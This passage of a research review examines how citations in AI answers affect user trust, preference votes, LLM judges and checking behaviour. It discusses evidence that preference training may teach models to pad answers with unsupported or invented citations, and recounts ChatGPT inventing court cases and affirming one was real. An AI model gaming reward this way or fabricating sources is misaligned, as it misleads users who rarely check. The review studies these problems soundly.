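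The researchers chose at random which answers would be wrong, so that last result is good evidence that errors did not prompt people to check. They picked the questions because the wrong answers were plausible, so an obvious mistake might still have prompted checking. People who checked also rarely did so by following a citation, since the chatbot had linked to only 1% of these outside pages.

The role of trust is less certain. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust in chatbots after the task, so people who had checked and found mistakes may have reported less trust as a result. Asking before the task would have avoided this problem, but it still couldn't have shown whether trust keeps people from checking. To test that, researchers would have to change people's trust, for example by having some of them first use a chatbot that made obvious mistakes.

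Measuring how checking sources affects trust is simpler than measuring how trust affects checking. Researchers could have everyone rate their trust in an answer, require a random half to open its sources, and then have everyone rate it again. Repeating this with sources that support the answer and sources that don't would show whether people lose trust because they checked or because of what they found.

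### Why citations might raise trust

Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. One is social proof, the tendency to accept something because other people seem to accept it. A citation suggests that somebody outside the system has endorsed the answer. The other comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who describes trusting someone as being willing not to monitor them. They add that the chance to monitor can itself build trust, even if nobody takes it. For example, a customer might feel reassured by a mechanic who offers to let them watch the repair.

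Li and Aral instead write of a "veneer of rigor". On this account, people associate links and numbered notes with careful work and respond to their appearance. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of chatbot layouts, describes similar older theories of online credibility. In one of them, a feature of a page affects credibility only if the reader notices it and then interprets it. A citation number is easy to notice and interpret as a good sign, but a fault in the cited page has no effect until someone opens the page.

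The existing results fit the third explanation best, but they don't rule out the others. Most participants in the random-link experiment never saw whose page a number pointed to, so any endorsement came from an unknown source. Five citations also earned no more trust than one, though they should have if each counted as another endorsement. But social proof can matter when it is explicit. In the larger experiment, answers that most users had supposedly found helpful scored 0.213 points higher than answers that few had, a bigger difference than references made.

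The idea that being able to check citations reassures readers has less direct support. It would explain why citations raised trust among people who never used them, but so would the mere appearance of citations. The written explanation of AI search partly tested the idea. It told readers that high-quality web results supported the answers, and it had no effect on average trust. But it also warned of misinterpretation and bias, so the reassurance and the warning may have cancelled out.

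Some fairly simple experiments could separate the three accounts. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only cause.

| Change to the answer | Social proof | Option to check | Appearance of rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher beside each citation and vary its reputation | Respected publishers raise trust more | No difference, if all the pages are easy to open | No difference, if all the citations look alike |
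| Keep the named sources but tell readers that the links are disabled | The gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Replace the citations with numbered notes that only define terms | No gain | No gain | A gain among readers who don't open the notes |

None of these would test a fourth possibility, that people have learned from experience that answers with sources are more often right. In that case, relying on citations would be a reasonable habit that fails when a system attaches them carelessly. Researchers could test this by having people use a system for several weeks and telling them after each answer whether it was correct. For half of them, answers with citations would be right more often than answers without, and for the other half, both kinds would be right equally often. If trust in citations comes from experience, the second group should gradually stop trusting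 cited answers more than uncited ones.

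## How citations relate to preference votes

The trust experiments had people rate one answer at a time, but reward models learn from preference votes. If voters favour answers with more citations, models could learn to add citations whether or not they support the answer. In one large set of public votes, answers with more irrelevant citations won more often, which seems to justify this worry. Votes by academic researchers show a different pattern. The evidence that training turns such preferences into extra citations is indirect.

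### Search Arena

Search Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous AI systems with web search the same question and vote for the better answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven weeks of the site's data, from March to May 2025. The data include 24,069 conversations with 13 models and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and chose their own questions. Only about a fifth of these were requests for a specific fact. The rest were requests for things like recommendations, analysis or practical instructions.

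Both answers had clickable citations and an expandable list of references. The researchers say they stored the conversations, the votes and the addresses of the pages each system retrieved, but they do not mention recording whether voters opened any of those pages.

The votes also reflect personal taste. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

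### From coefficients to win rates

Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which works like the standard reward model but gives a strength score to each system instead of each answer. They then added features of the answers, such as length:

Lead of A over B = strength of A − strength of B + coefficient × (feature of A − feature of B)

The formula given earlier for reward models turns this lead into a probability of winning.

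The strength scores account for how good each system is on average, so a positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature won more often than expected from the strength of their systems. The table converts each coefficient into answer A's win rate when the two systems are equally strong and A is one unit ahead on that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
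| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | No clear change from 50% |

The features enter the model as "normalized differences". If the researchers followed the usual practice, one unit is one standard deviation, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives its size in words or citations, so readers can't tell from the table how much a single extra citation matters.

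The effect of citation count was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance. After adjustment for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media did slightly better, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. After looking at some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events.

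### Whether voters noticed irrelevant citations

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether citations supported their claims, using about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages and dropped conversations with pages they couldn't retrieve, which left 780. A Gemini model split each answer into claims paired with their cited pages, then labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. People checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

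The researchers conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations". The coefficients for the two types of citation are close, but there are three reasons to doubt that conclusion.

The most serious confounder is answer length. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to include both supporting and irrelevant citations. If voters liked longer answers, the coefficients for both kinds of citation would be positive even if nobody looked at a citation. The researchers describe adding the three citation counts to the model, but they don't mention also adjusting for length or the total number of claims. Elsewhere they fit a model with length, citation count and source type together, but they report only how it changed the ranking of the systems.

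Another problem is that each coefficient is for a typical difference in citation count between two answers, not for a single citation. Similar coefficients therefore don't mean that voters gave each kind of citation similar credit. Suppose that two answers typically differ by four supporting citations and two irrelevant ones. One irrelevant citation would then add 0.137 to an answer's lead (0.273 ÷ 2), almost twice the 0.071 from a supporting one (0.285 ÷ 4). If the typical differences were reversed, a supporting citation would add about twice as much as an irrelevant one.

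The label "irrelevant" also covers different faults. The Gemini model had no label for a page that is on the right topic but lacks the claim. The researchers inspected citations labeled irrelevant and found loosely related sources and claims that differed slightly from the page's content. Many of these citations would look fine to someone who glanced at the page.

The null result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret. Voters may not have noticed the contradictions, or there may have been too few in 780 conversations to measure their effect.

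### Votes by researchers

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. For each question, the site retrieved 30 passages from scientific papers and gave the same passages to two models. It then removed formatting such as bold text from the answers and put the citations into a standard style.

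Zhao and colleagues ran their own Bradley-Terry analysis and found a coefficient of only 0.039 for the number of citations, equivalent to a 51.0% chance of winning. When they had an LLM judge label the citations, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 (a 53.9% win rate) and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154 (46.2%). Length alone can't explain this pattern, because it would push both coefficients in the same direction. But voters may have been reacting to errors in the text instead of to the citations, since a model that misreads a paper will often describe it wrongly.

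*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, leaving out ties and pairs in which either answer had no citations. It also analysed 169 comparisons from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study in which 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, compared GPT-4.1 mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to questions based on survey articles.

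Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it predicts the winner from differences between two answers, but it also allows results to vary between groups in the data. For example, one AI model might win more often on medical questions and another on engineering questions, and citations might matter more in one subject than in another. The mixed-effects model estimates these variations together with the overall effects, so that one unusual subject or pair of AI models doesn't distort the average. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals.

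| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched references | Not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

A mismatched reference is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Readers can spot one without opening any sources, so the penalty for it fits the earlier finding that people reacted to visible warnings but not to bad links.

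The ResearchQA effects are much larger but less reliable. They come from few comparisons, and the analysis has no term for which of the two models wrote an answer. If annotators preferred one model for some other reason, the analysis would attribute some of that preference to every feature more common in its answers. The SciArena analysis includes terms for the models, but none for individual voters. The 102 researchers cast about 120 of these votes each on average, so a few people with strong preferences could make the results look more certain than they are.

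### What "fewer citations" means

The preference for variety and the preference for fewer citations are easier to reconcile once it is clear how Hou and colleagues measured variety. They used the Shannon index, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources:

Variety = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. Take four answers about the Port Velmar lighthouse:

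| Citations in the answer | Number of citations | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Four pages, once each | 4 | 2.00 |
| Four pages, twice each | 8 | 2.00 |
| One page five times, three others once each | 8 | 1.55 |
| Eight pages, once each | 8 | 3.00 |

The model estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The second answer has twice as many citations as the first but the same variety. The negative effect of citation count therefore applies mainly to citing the same sources again, not to consulting more sources.

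An answer that cites more sources usually scores higher on both measures. If we simply add the two effects, an answer one standard deviation ahead on both would be about 1.8 points less likely to win in SciArena and about 5.2 points more likely to win in ResearchQA. So researchers did not consistently prefer shorter reference lists.

### Why Search Arena and SciArena differ

Part of the disagreement comes from this difference in measurement. Miroyan and colleagues describe their count as the number of cited sources, which is closer to the variety of sources than to Hou and colleagues' citation count. The choice of controls matters too. On largely the same SciArena votes, citation count had a slightly positive effect in Zhao and colleagues' analysis and a negative effect in the mixed-effects model.

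Another likely cause is that each system in Search Arena ran its own searches. A system that searched more could find better material and also cite more pages, so the number of citations may partly measure search quality. For example, Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one. It also wrote longer answers and cited more sources with the larger setting. In SciArena, both models received the same passages, so an extra citation couldn't reflect a better search.

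The voters also differed in what they knew and needed. A researcher who asks about their own field may recognise a cited paper and know roughly what it found. Someone who asks Search Arena to compare laptops probably doesn't know what the cited pages say. This could explain why unsupported citations counted against an answer only in SciArena, but no study has shown both groups the same pairs of answers.

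The studies don't show whether the difference arose because the academic annotators checked the sources and the public didn't. Hou and colleagues note that annotators in both academic datasets had access to the sources, but neither Hou's team nor the teams that collected the votes report recording whether anyone opened them.

All these analyses are correlational, as both Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues stress. They also mostly compare answers that have more citations with answers that have fewer. In the experiment with random links, trust was higher when an answer had citations, but no higher with five than with one. Hou and colleagues excluded answers without citations, so their results can't show whether voters prefer some citations to none.

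An experiment would give clearer evidence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of LLM judges, describes adding a fake citation to the weaker of two answers and changing nothing else. The same design would suit human voters. If more people vote for the weaker answer when it has the citation, the citation must have caused the change. Recording which sources voters opened would also show whether those who checked were less easily swayed.

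### How LLM judges react to citations

LLM judges often disagree with human voters. On a test set of 2,000 SciArena votes, the best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested picked the answer that the voting researcher preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena and ResearchQA pairs to four open models, showing each pair in both orders. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained to judge answers. None could open the sources. The table gives the SciArena results in percentage points, as before.

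| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

All four judges favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. The judges differed on the number of citations, and only Skywork-Critic strongly favoured fewer. In ResearchQA, neither the number of citations nor mismatched references had a significant effect on any judge, although answers with mismatched references did about ten points worse with human annotators.

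Hou and colleagues also corrupted the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer itself. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or shuffling the words in the titles caused the judges to choose that answer 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less often.

Wrong past years lowered preference more than future years did, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. This may be because a random past year makes the research look badly out of date.

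Swapping the web addresses between references, so that the titles no longer matched their links, affected the judges much less. Preference fell by 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. Swapped addresses are the more serious fault for a reader who wants to check a claim, because the links open the wrong papers. A judge without web access can easily notice a garbled title but is unlikely to catch a wrong address.

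### From votes to padded answers

Training on votes could lead models to pad their answers with citations even if the voters ignored citations. As Hou and colleagues point out, a judge can learn to rely on a feature that didn't cause people's preferences. Even if Search Arena's voters cared only about length, a reward model trained on their votes might still reward citations, though it might also learn to reward length directly.

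A small bias toward citations could have a large effect, because adding a citation is much easier than improving an answer. If Search Arena's trend held over larger differences, an answer three units ahead on citation count would beat an otherwise equal one about 65% of the time. A system that picks the highest-scoring of many drafts, as WebGPT did, could favour drafts with many citations without further training.

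Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others use their data to train reward models, but did not train one themselves. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Skywork-Critic, which was built to supply this kind of judgement. Training a model on its preferences would discourage citing the same sources repeatedly but might encourage citing more sources. Hou and colleagues did not test this.

Naboulsi provides some evidence about what happens during training. The study counted citations in answers to the same 900 questions at successive stages, using four versions of the prompt. The models had no search tool, so they wrote the references from memory. Each model first learned to imitate example answers, then went through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average number of citations per answer.

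| Model | Before either stage | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Citations per answer rose by 53% to 75% during preference training. Much of this increase came from answers that would otherwise have had no citations. Among answers with at least one citation, the average rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. Compared with the untrained models, the odds that an answer contained an invented reference were about 10 times as high after imitation training and 17 times as high after preference training, although the margins of error of the two figures overlap.

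A reward for citing would produce this, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward, so the cause could be something else, such as longer answers. The results also don't show whether the preferred answers in the training data had more citations than the rejected ones.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were properly formatted, with no information about whether the references existed. It scored answers from the final version of OLMo 2 above those from the untrained version in 86% of pairs. The difference came almost entirely from the number of citations, because when both answers had the same number, the model scored them equally in 856 of 904 pairs. However, the model was trained on answers from untrained and trained models, not on human votes. The result shows that a crude scoring rule would reward extra citations,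 but not that developers' reward models do.

The full path from human votes to padded answers is therefore an inference. To test it, researchers could train one reward model on votes for answers shown with citations and another on votes for the same answers shown without them. They could then train two copies of a model, one with each reward model, and compare how many unsupported citations each copy adds.

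Developers can also design a reward that penalizes padding. In the citation reward that Shao and colleagues used for their research agent, a claim that needs no citation gets full marks for recall if it has none, but zero if the agent attaches a page that doesn't support it.

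## How often people open the cited sources

None of the teams that collected the preference votes reports recording whether voters opened a source, but other researchers have logged how often ordinary readers do. Most of the rates they found are between 1% and 12%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because some teams measured them per visit to a results page and others per conversation, single message or long report. Some also counted hovering over a link.

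### Google's AI summaries

The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

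Pew knew which addresses people had visited but not what had appeared on their screens. So in April, the researchers reran the searches and saved the results, including up to three of the links cited in each summary. They counted a click if the next page a person visited matched one of the saved links.

This method can miss clicks because Google may have changed a summary between March and April, and because many summaries cited more than three sources. It can also overcount, because Pew credited the summary with any click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. The 1% is a share of all visits to pages with a summary, including visits by people who never read it. On a phone, Google may hide the sources until the user taps "Show more".

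Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for search wording and differences between people. People still clicked ordinary results less often when a summary appeared. The researchers stress that they can't show the summaries caused this. Even if they did, the drop would mostly reflect website traffic rather than checking, since people open ordinary results to find answers as well as to check them.

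Google told Search Engine Journal that the study had a "flawed methodology" and used a set of searches that did not represent its traffic. The company did not give its own click rate for cited links. Aaron Smith, one of the Pew researchers, told the BBC that the findings broadly agreed with those of web analytics firms, according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. An unusual mix of searches could distort the comparison between 8% and 15%, but it would have to be very unusual to produce a 1% rate if people commonly opened cited links.

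### ChatGPT and a research tool

A larger set of logs suggests that Pew's method missed some clicks. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. The records show which site a visitor came from, so the researchers didn't have to match clicks to a list of links saved weeks later. They found that 31.1% of Google searches led to a visit to an outside site, more than twice the rate in Pew's data. The two studies used different panels and definitions, but even if Pew missed half of all clicks on cited links, the true rate would be only about 2%.

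Shi and colleagues divided ChatGPT use into sessions, counting a conversation as a new session if the user returned to it after more than an hour. Users visited an outside site from ChatGPT in 5.4% of about 409,000 sessions. In July 2025, the one month with good data on individual messages, logged-in users visited an outside site after 1.3% of their messages. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it during the ten months studied.

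These figures are a poor measure of how often people check citations. ChatGPT answers many requests without searching the web, so a session in which someone asked for a poem counts as one without a visit. Some visits were probably to use a website, such as an online tool, rather than to check a source, and the logs don't show which link a person clicked. The rate was also much higher in some settings, reaching 13.6% when people were mostly browsing sites for software developers and 12.9% when they were browsing academic research.

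Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI, writes reports with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to the paper's page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta's logs in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* and had an LLM judge rate the quality of the reports. Users followed at least one link to a paper's page in 5.5% of the high-quality reports and 3.8% of the low-quality ones.

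That is a low rate for people doing research, but it leaves out anyone who read only the excerpts. Use of the excerpts rose by 27% between a person's first question and their fourth. Some of this rise could have come from less interested users leaving, but people may also learn to use evidence that is easy to reach.

### Wikipedia readers as a baseline

Readers seldom opened references before AI answers existed. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) found that readers of the English Wikipedia clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views, with rates of 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. They clicked references more often in short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many wanted information the article lacked.

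| Where | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Google, Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary that led to a click on one of its first three cited links | 1% |
| ChatGPT, Shi and colleagues | Messages followed by a visit to an outside site | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT, Shi and colleagues | Sessions with at least one visit to an outside site | 5.4% |
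| Asta, Haddad and colleagues | Reports with at least one click through to a paper's page | 3.8% to 5.5% |

People may therefore open the sources of AI answers at least as often as they open Wikipedia's. But Wikipedia readers can rely to some extent on other people's checks, because thousands of people read the same article and its editors can remove a bad reference. An AI system often writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't open the citation, probably nobody will.

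### People asked to judge accuracy

People might check sources more often if their task is to decide whether an answer is right. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The researchers asked them to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but did not mention the references.

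Among the systems tested, ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for citations, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated less accurate.

The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are per answer or per reference. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one source per answer, which would be a reasonable spot check. If they instead clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for about seven in eight answers.

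Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" between the low click rates and the high satisfaction. But a student can be satisfied with a clear answer without being sure it is true, and many students already know why leaves change colour. The study also had only 12 participants, all from one university, which is too few to give a reliable click rate for people in general.

These students most closely resemble raters who can open sources but don't have to. The paid raters in the 2023 audit had to read the cited pages, and those for WebGPT and GopherCite worked from quotations. In the experiment with random links, participants checked 9.77% of cited answers, but that figure includes hovering over a citation as a check.

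Researchers therefore know very little about how often raters open sources when they are free to choose. Developers could easily find out by logging clicks on the voting page.

### Who checks, and when

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues, described earlier, found far more checking than any of these logs show. Participants visited at least one outside page that wasn't an AI tool for about 55% of the questions. They had several reasons to do so, since they earned a small bonus for each question they answered, had a "Web Search" button below the chatbot, and knew that a browser extension was recording their visits. Opening the Google results page with that button also counted as a visit, so some participants may have read no further than the search results.

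People were more likely to visit such a page if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in rated difficulty went with odds about 1.5 times as high. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had looked it up and found a different answer. Knowing more about AI did not make people check more often, but it did help them reject the chatbot's wrong answers.

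A chatbot's warm, enthusiastic tone also did not change how often people checked its answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could look elsewhere in both cases.

Visiting more of these pages also didn't make participants more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages disagree. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's page on the subject ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who had received the wrong answer could check it there and become more confident in it.

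Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, also found little connection between checking and being right. They watched 22 people answer four health questions with a search engine and a chatbot that gave no sources. Participants used only the chatbot in 17 of the 88 tasks, and the researchers saw an attempt to verify its answer in one of those 17. Across all the tasks, the correlation between verifying and answering correctly was 0.03.

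That doesn't make checking useless, because people used both tools more often on the harder questions. But they most often checked a source by judging its name or appearance, which is a weak form of verification. On one question, participants did much worse after searching. Before the search, 59% correctly said that traction does not help low back pain. Afterwards only 14% did, while their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of 7.

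The participants who used only the chatbot started out more confident than those who used both tools. People may therefore save their effort for questions they know little about, which is sensible if they can tell which questions those are.

### When it makes sense not to check

Click logs record whether readers opened a source, but not whether they believed the answer or whether their belief was stronger than the evidence justified. We would need to know at least those two things before concluding from low click rates that people trust AI answers too much.

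Readers who don't click may check an answer against what they already know or search again in different words, which Pew would count as continuing to search. Shi and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions took place within half an hour of a visit to Google, Bing or Yahoo. Most of those visits may have been unrelated to the answer, but some could have been checks that don't appear in the click rates. Other readers may doubt an answer and ignore it.

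People also click for reasons other than doubt. Haddad and colleagues treat clicks on paper links as a sign that a report succeeded, because users who clicked were more likely to come back. Low-quality reports received fewer clicks, but they would have received more if people clicked mainly to investigate bad answers.

Even a reader who believes an answer may be right not to check it. A check is worth making when:

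Chance of error × cost of the error > effort of checking

Suppose it takes one minute to check a statement, about as long as each one took in the 2023 audit. A reader sees in a generative search engine's answer that the Port Velmar lighthouse is 23 metres tall and that visitors can climb it this Sunday.

| How the reader will use the answer | Estimated chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Worth a one-minute check? |
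|---|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy idle curiosity about the height | 10% | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes | No |
| To plan a 90-minute trip to climb the tower | 10% | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
| To plan the same trip, but trusting the engine more | 1% | 90 minutes | 0.9 minutes | Apparently not |

If the true chance of error is 10%, not checking is the right choice for the reader in the first row but a mistake for the reader in the third. A click log would record the same thing for both. If citations make readers underestimate the chance of error, they could move people from the second row to the third.

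The rule also assumes that a check will reveal any error. If checking the cited page reveals only half of the errors, the expected saving in the second row falls from 9 minutes to 4.5. That still justifies the check, but it would not justify one that took an hour.

Many statements are true even though their cited sources don't support them, so a reader can't use the failure rate from a citation audit as the chance of error. To find out whether people check too little, researchers would have to ask them how likely they thought an answer was to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. They could then compare the estimated likelihood of error with how often the answers were actually wrong.

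### What a spot check can find

Readers who do check may open only one link. Suppose an answer has six citations and each has a 25% chance of failing, close to the average in the 2023 audit. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one citation fails is:

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%

A reader who opens one citation at random will find a failure only 25% of the time. Opening two raises the chance to 44%, and opening three raises it to 58%. Even if the first citation is sound, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the other five fails.

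Readers would learn more from checking one citation if failures clustered in certain answers. In the extreme case, where all six citations fail in a quarter of answers and none fail in the rest, opening any one would show whether the other five fail too. In real systems, failures are probably partly clustered, since an engine that finds no good pages for a question is likely to attach several bad citations to its answer.

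Spot checks are better for judging a system than for judging one answer. Someone who opened one citation in each of ten answers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one failure, if failures were independent between answers. After a few dozen checks, they would have a rough idea of how often the system's citations fail.

At the rate Pew recorded, though, readers would learn this very slowly. People in the panel averaged about 14 searches with an AI summary that month. If they opened a cited link once for every 100 summaries, the average person would open one about every seven months. If a quarter of the citations failed, that person would find a bad one about every two and a half years. Google may show summaries more often now, which would shorten these intervals, but most people would still have little direct experience of bad citations.

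### Invented cases in court

The break-even rule suggests that people should nearly always check when a mistake would be expensive, but they don't always do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief and cited six court decisions that did not exist. Lawyers for the airline, Avianca, told the court they couldn't find the cases, and the judge later fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

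ChatGPT had given Schwartz names of cases without links, so he had no links to open. He tried to find one of the decisions, and when he couldn't, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered yes. He told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. In terms of the break-even rule, he knew an error would be serious but put the chance of this kind of error at almost zero.

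Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The database had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. Some of the filings came from lawyers and others from people representing themselves.

The count can't show what share of lawyers fail to check. It includes only filings in which somebody discovered the problem and a court addressed it, so the actual number of filings with invented material must be higher. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI in total, and there is no record of how many lawyers found and removed an invented case before filing. The count could also have grown because AI use has spread or because judges are checking more closely.

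Courts are also better than most places at exposing invented sources, because the opposing side has the skill and a strong reason to look up every case. A person reading an AI answer at home has no opponent checking its sources.

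## Whether better displays and rating procedures lead people to check

By the break-even rule, people should check more answers if checking takes less effort. Designers have tried to reduce the effort by putting sources, quotations or confidence labels beside an answer. In experiments, some of these displays helped people reject wrong answers, while others made wrong answers more convincing. The best results came from showing people outside evidence without the AI's verdict on it, but few studies have tested this, and those studies mostly used good sources.

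### Seeing sources and opening them

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, though they didn't know that. The answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each version once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

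| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept fewer wrong answers, and they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when there were sources. But Theta's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment can't show how participants would have responded to bad citations.

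Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers had sources, so the table shows the effect of displaying sources. Participants decided whether to open them and did so in about a quarter of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any.

| Sources | Participant correct when Theta was right | Participant correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
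| Shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did best, but they may have been more careful to begin with. They still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when Theta was wrong. One of the links for the Brazil question led to the CIA World Factbook's page on the country, so a reader had to find Brazil's population there and compare it with the whole continent's.

Participants who saw sources without opening them also did slightly better than those who saw none. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources encourage slower, more careful thinking, but that doesn't explain this gap well, because participants who left sources unopened spent only slightly longer on a question (1.08 minutes on average) than those who had no sources (about 1.02 minutes). Participants may have opened sources mainly on harder questions, leaving easier ones in the unopened group.

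Sources also raised participants' confidence in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two-thirds of participants who saw them still gave the wrong answer. Sources can therefore reduce mistakes while making people more confident overall.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could spot these contradictions without opening a source. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve questions had a self-contradicting explanation, so differences between the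 questions could account for some of the gap.

### What people say about checking, and what labels change

*When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025, all of whom used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% verified answers some of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did.

This survey finding is compatible with the low click rates in the logs. Someone who checks one answer in fifty still verifies "some of the time". The survey asked about seven ways of checking, including talking to a friend and comparing several chatbots, most of which would not involve clicking a cited link. Respondents may also have overstated how much they check.

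The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and the answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. Some answers had no label. Others had source icons, source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence.

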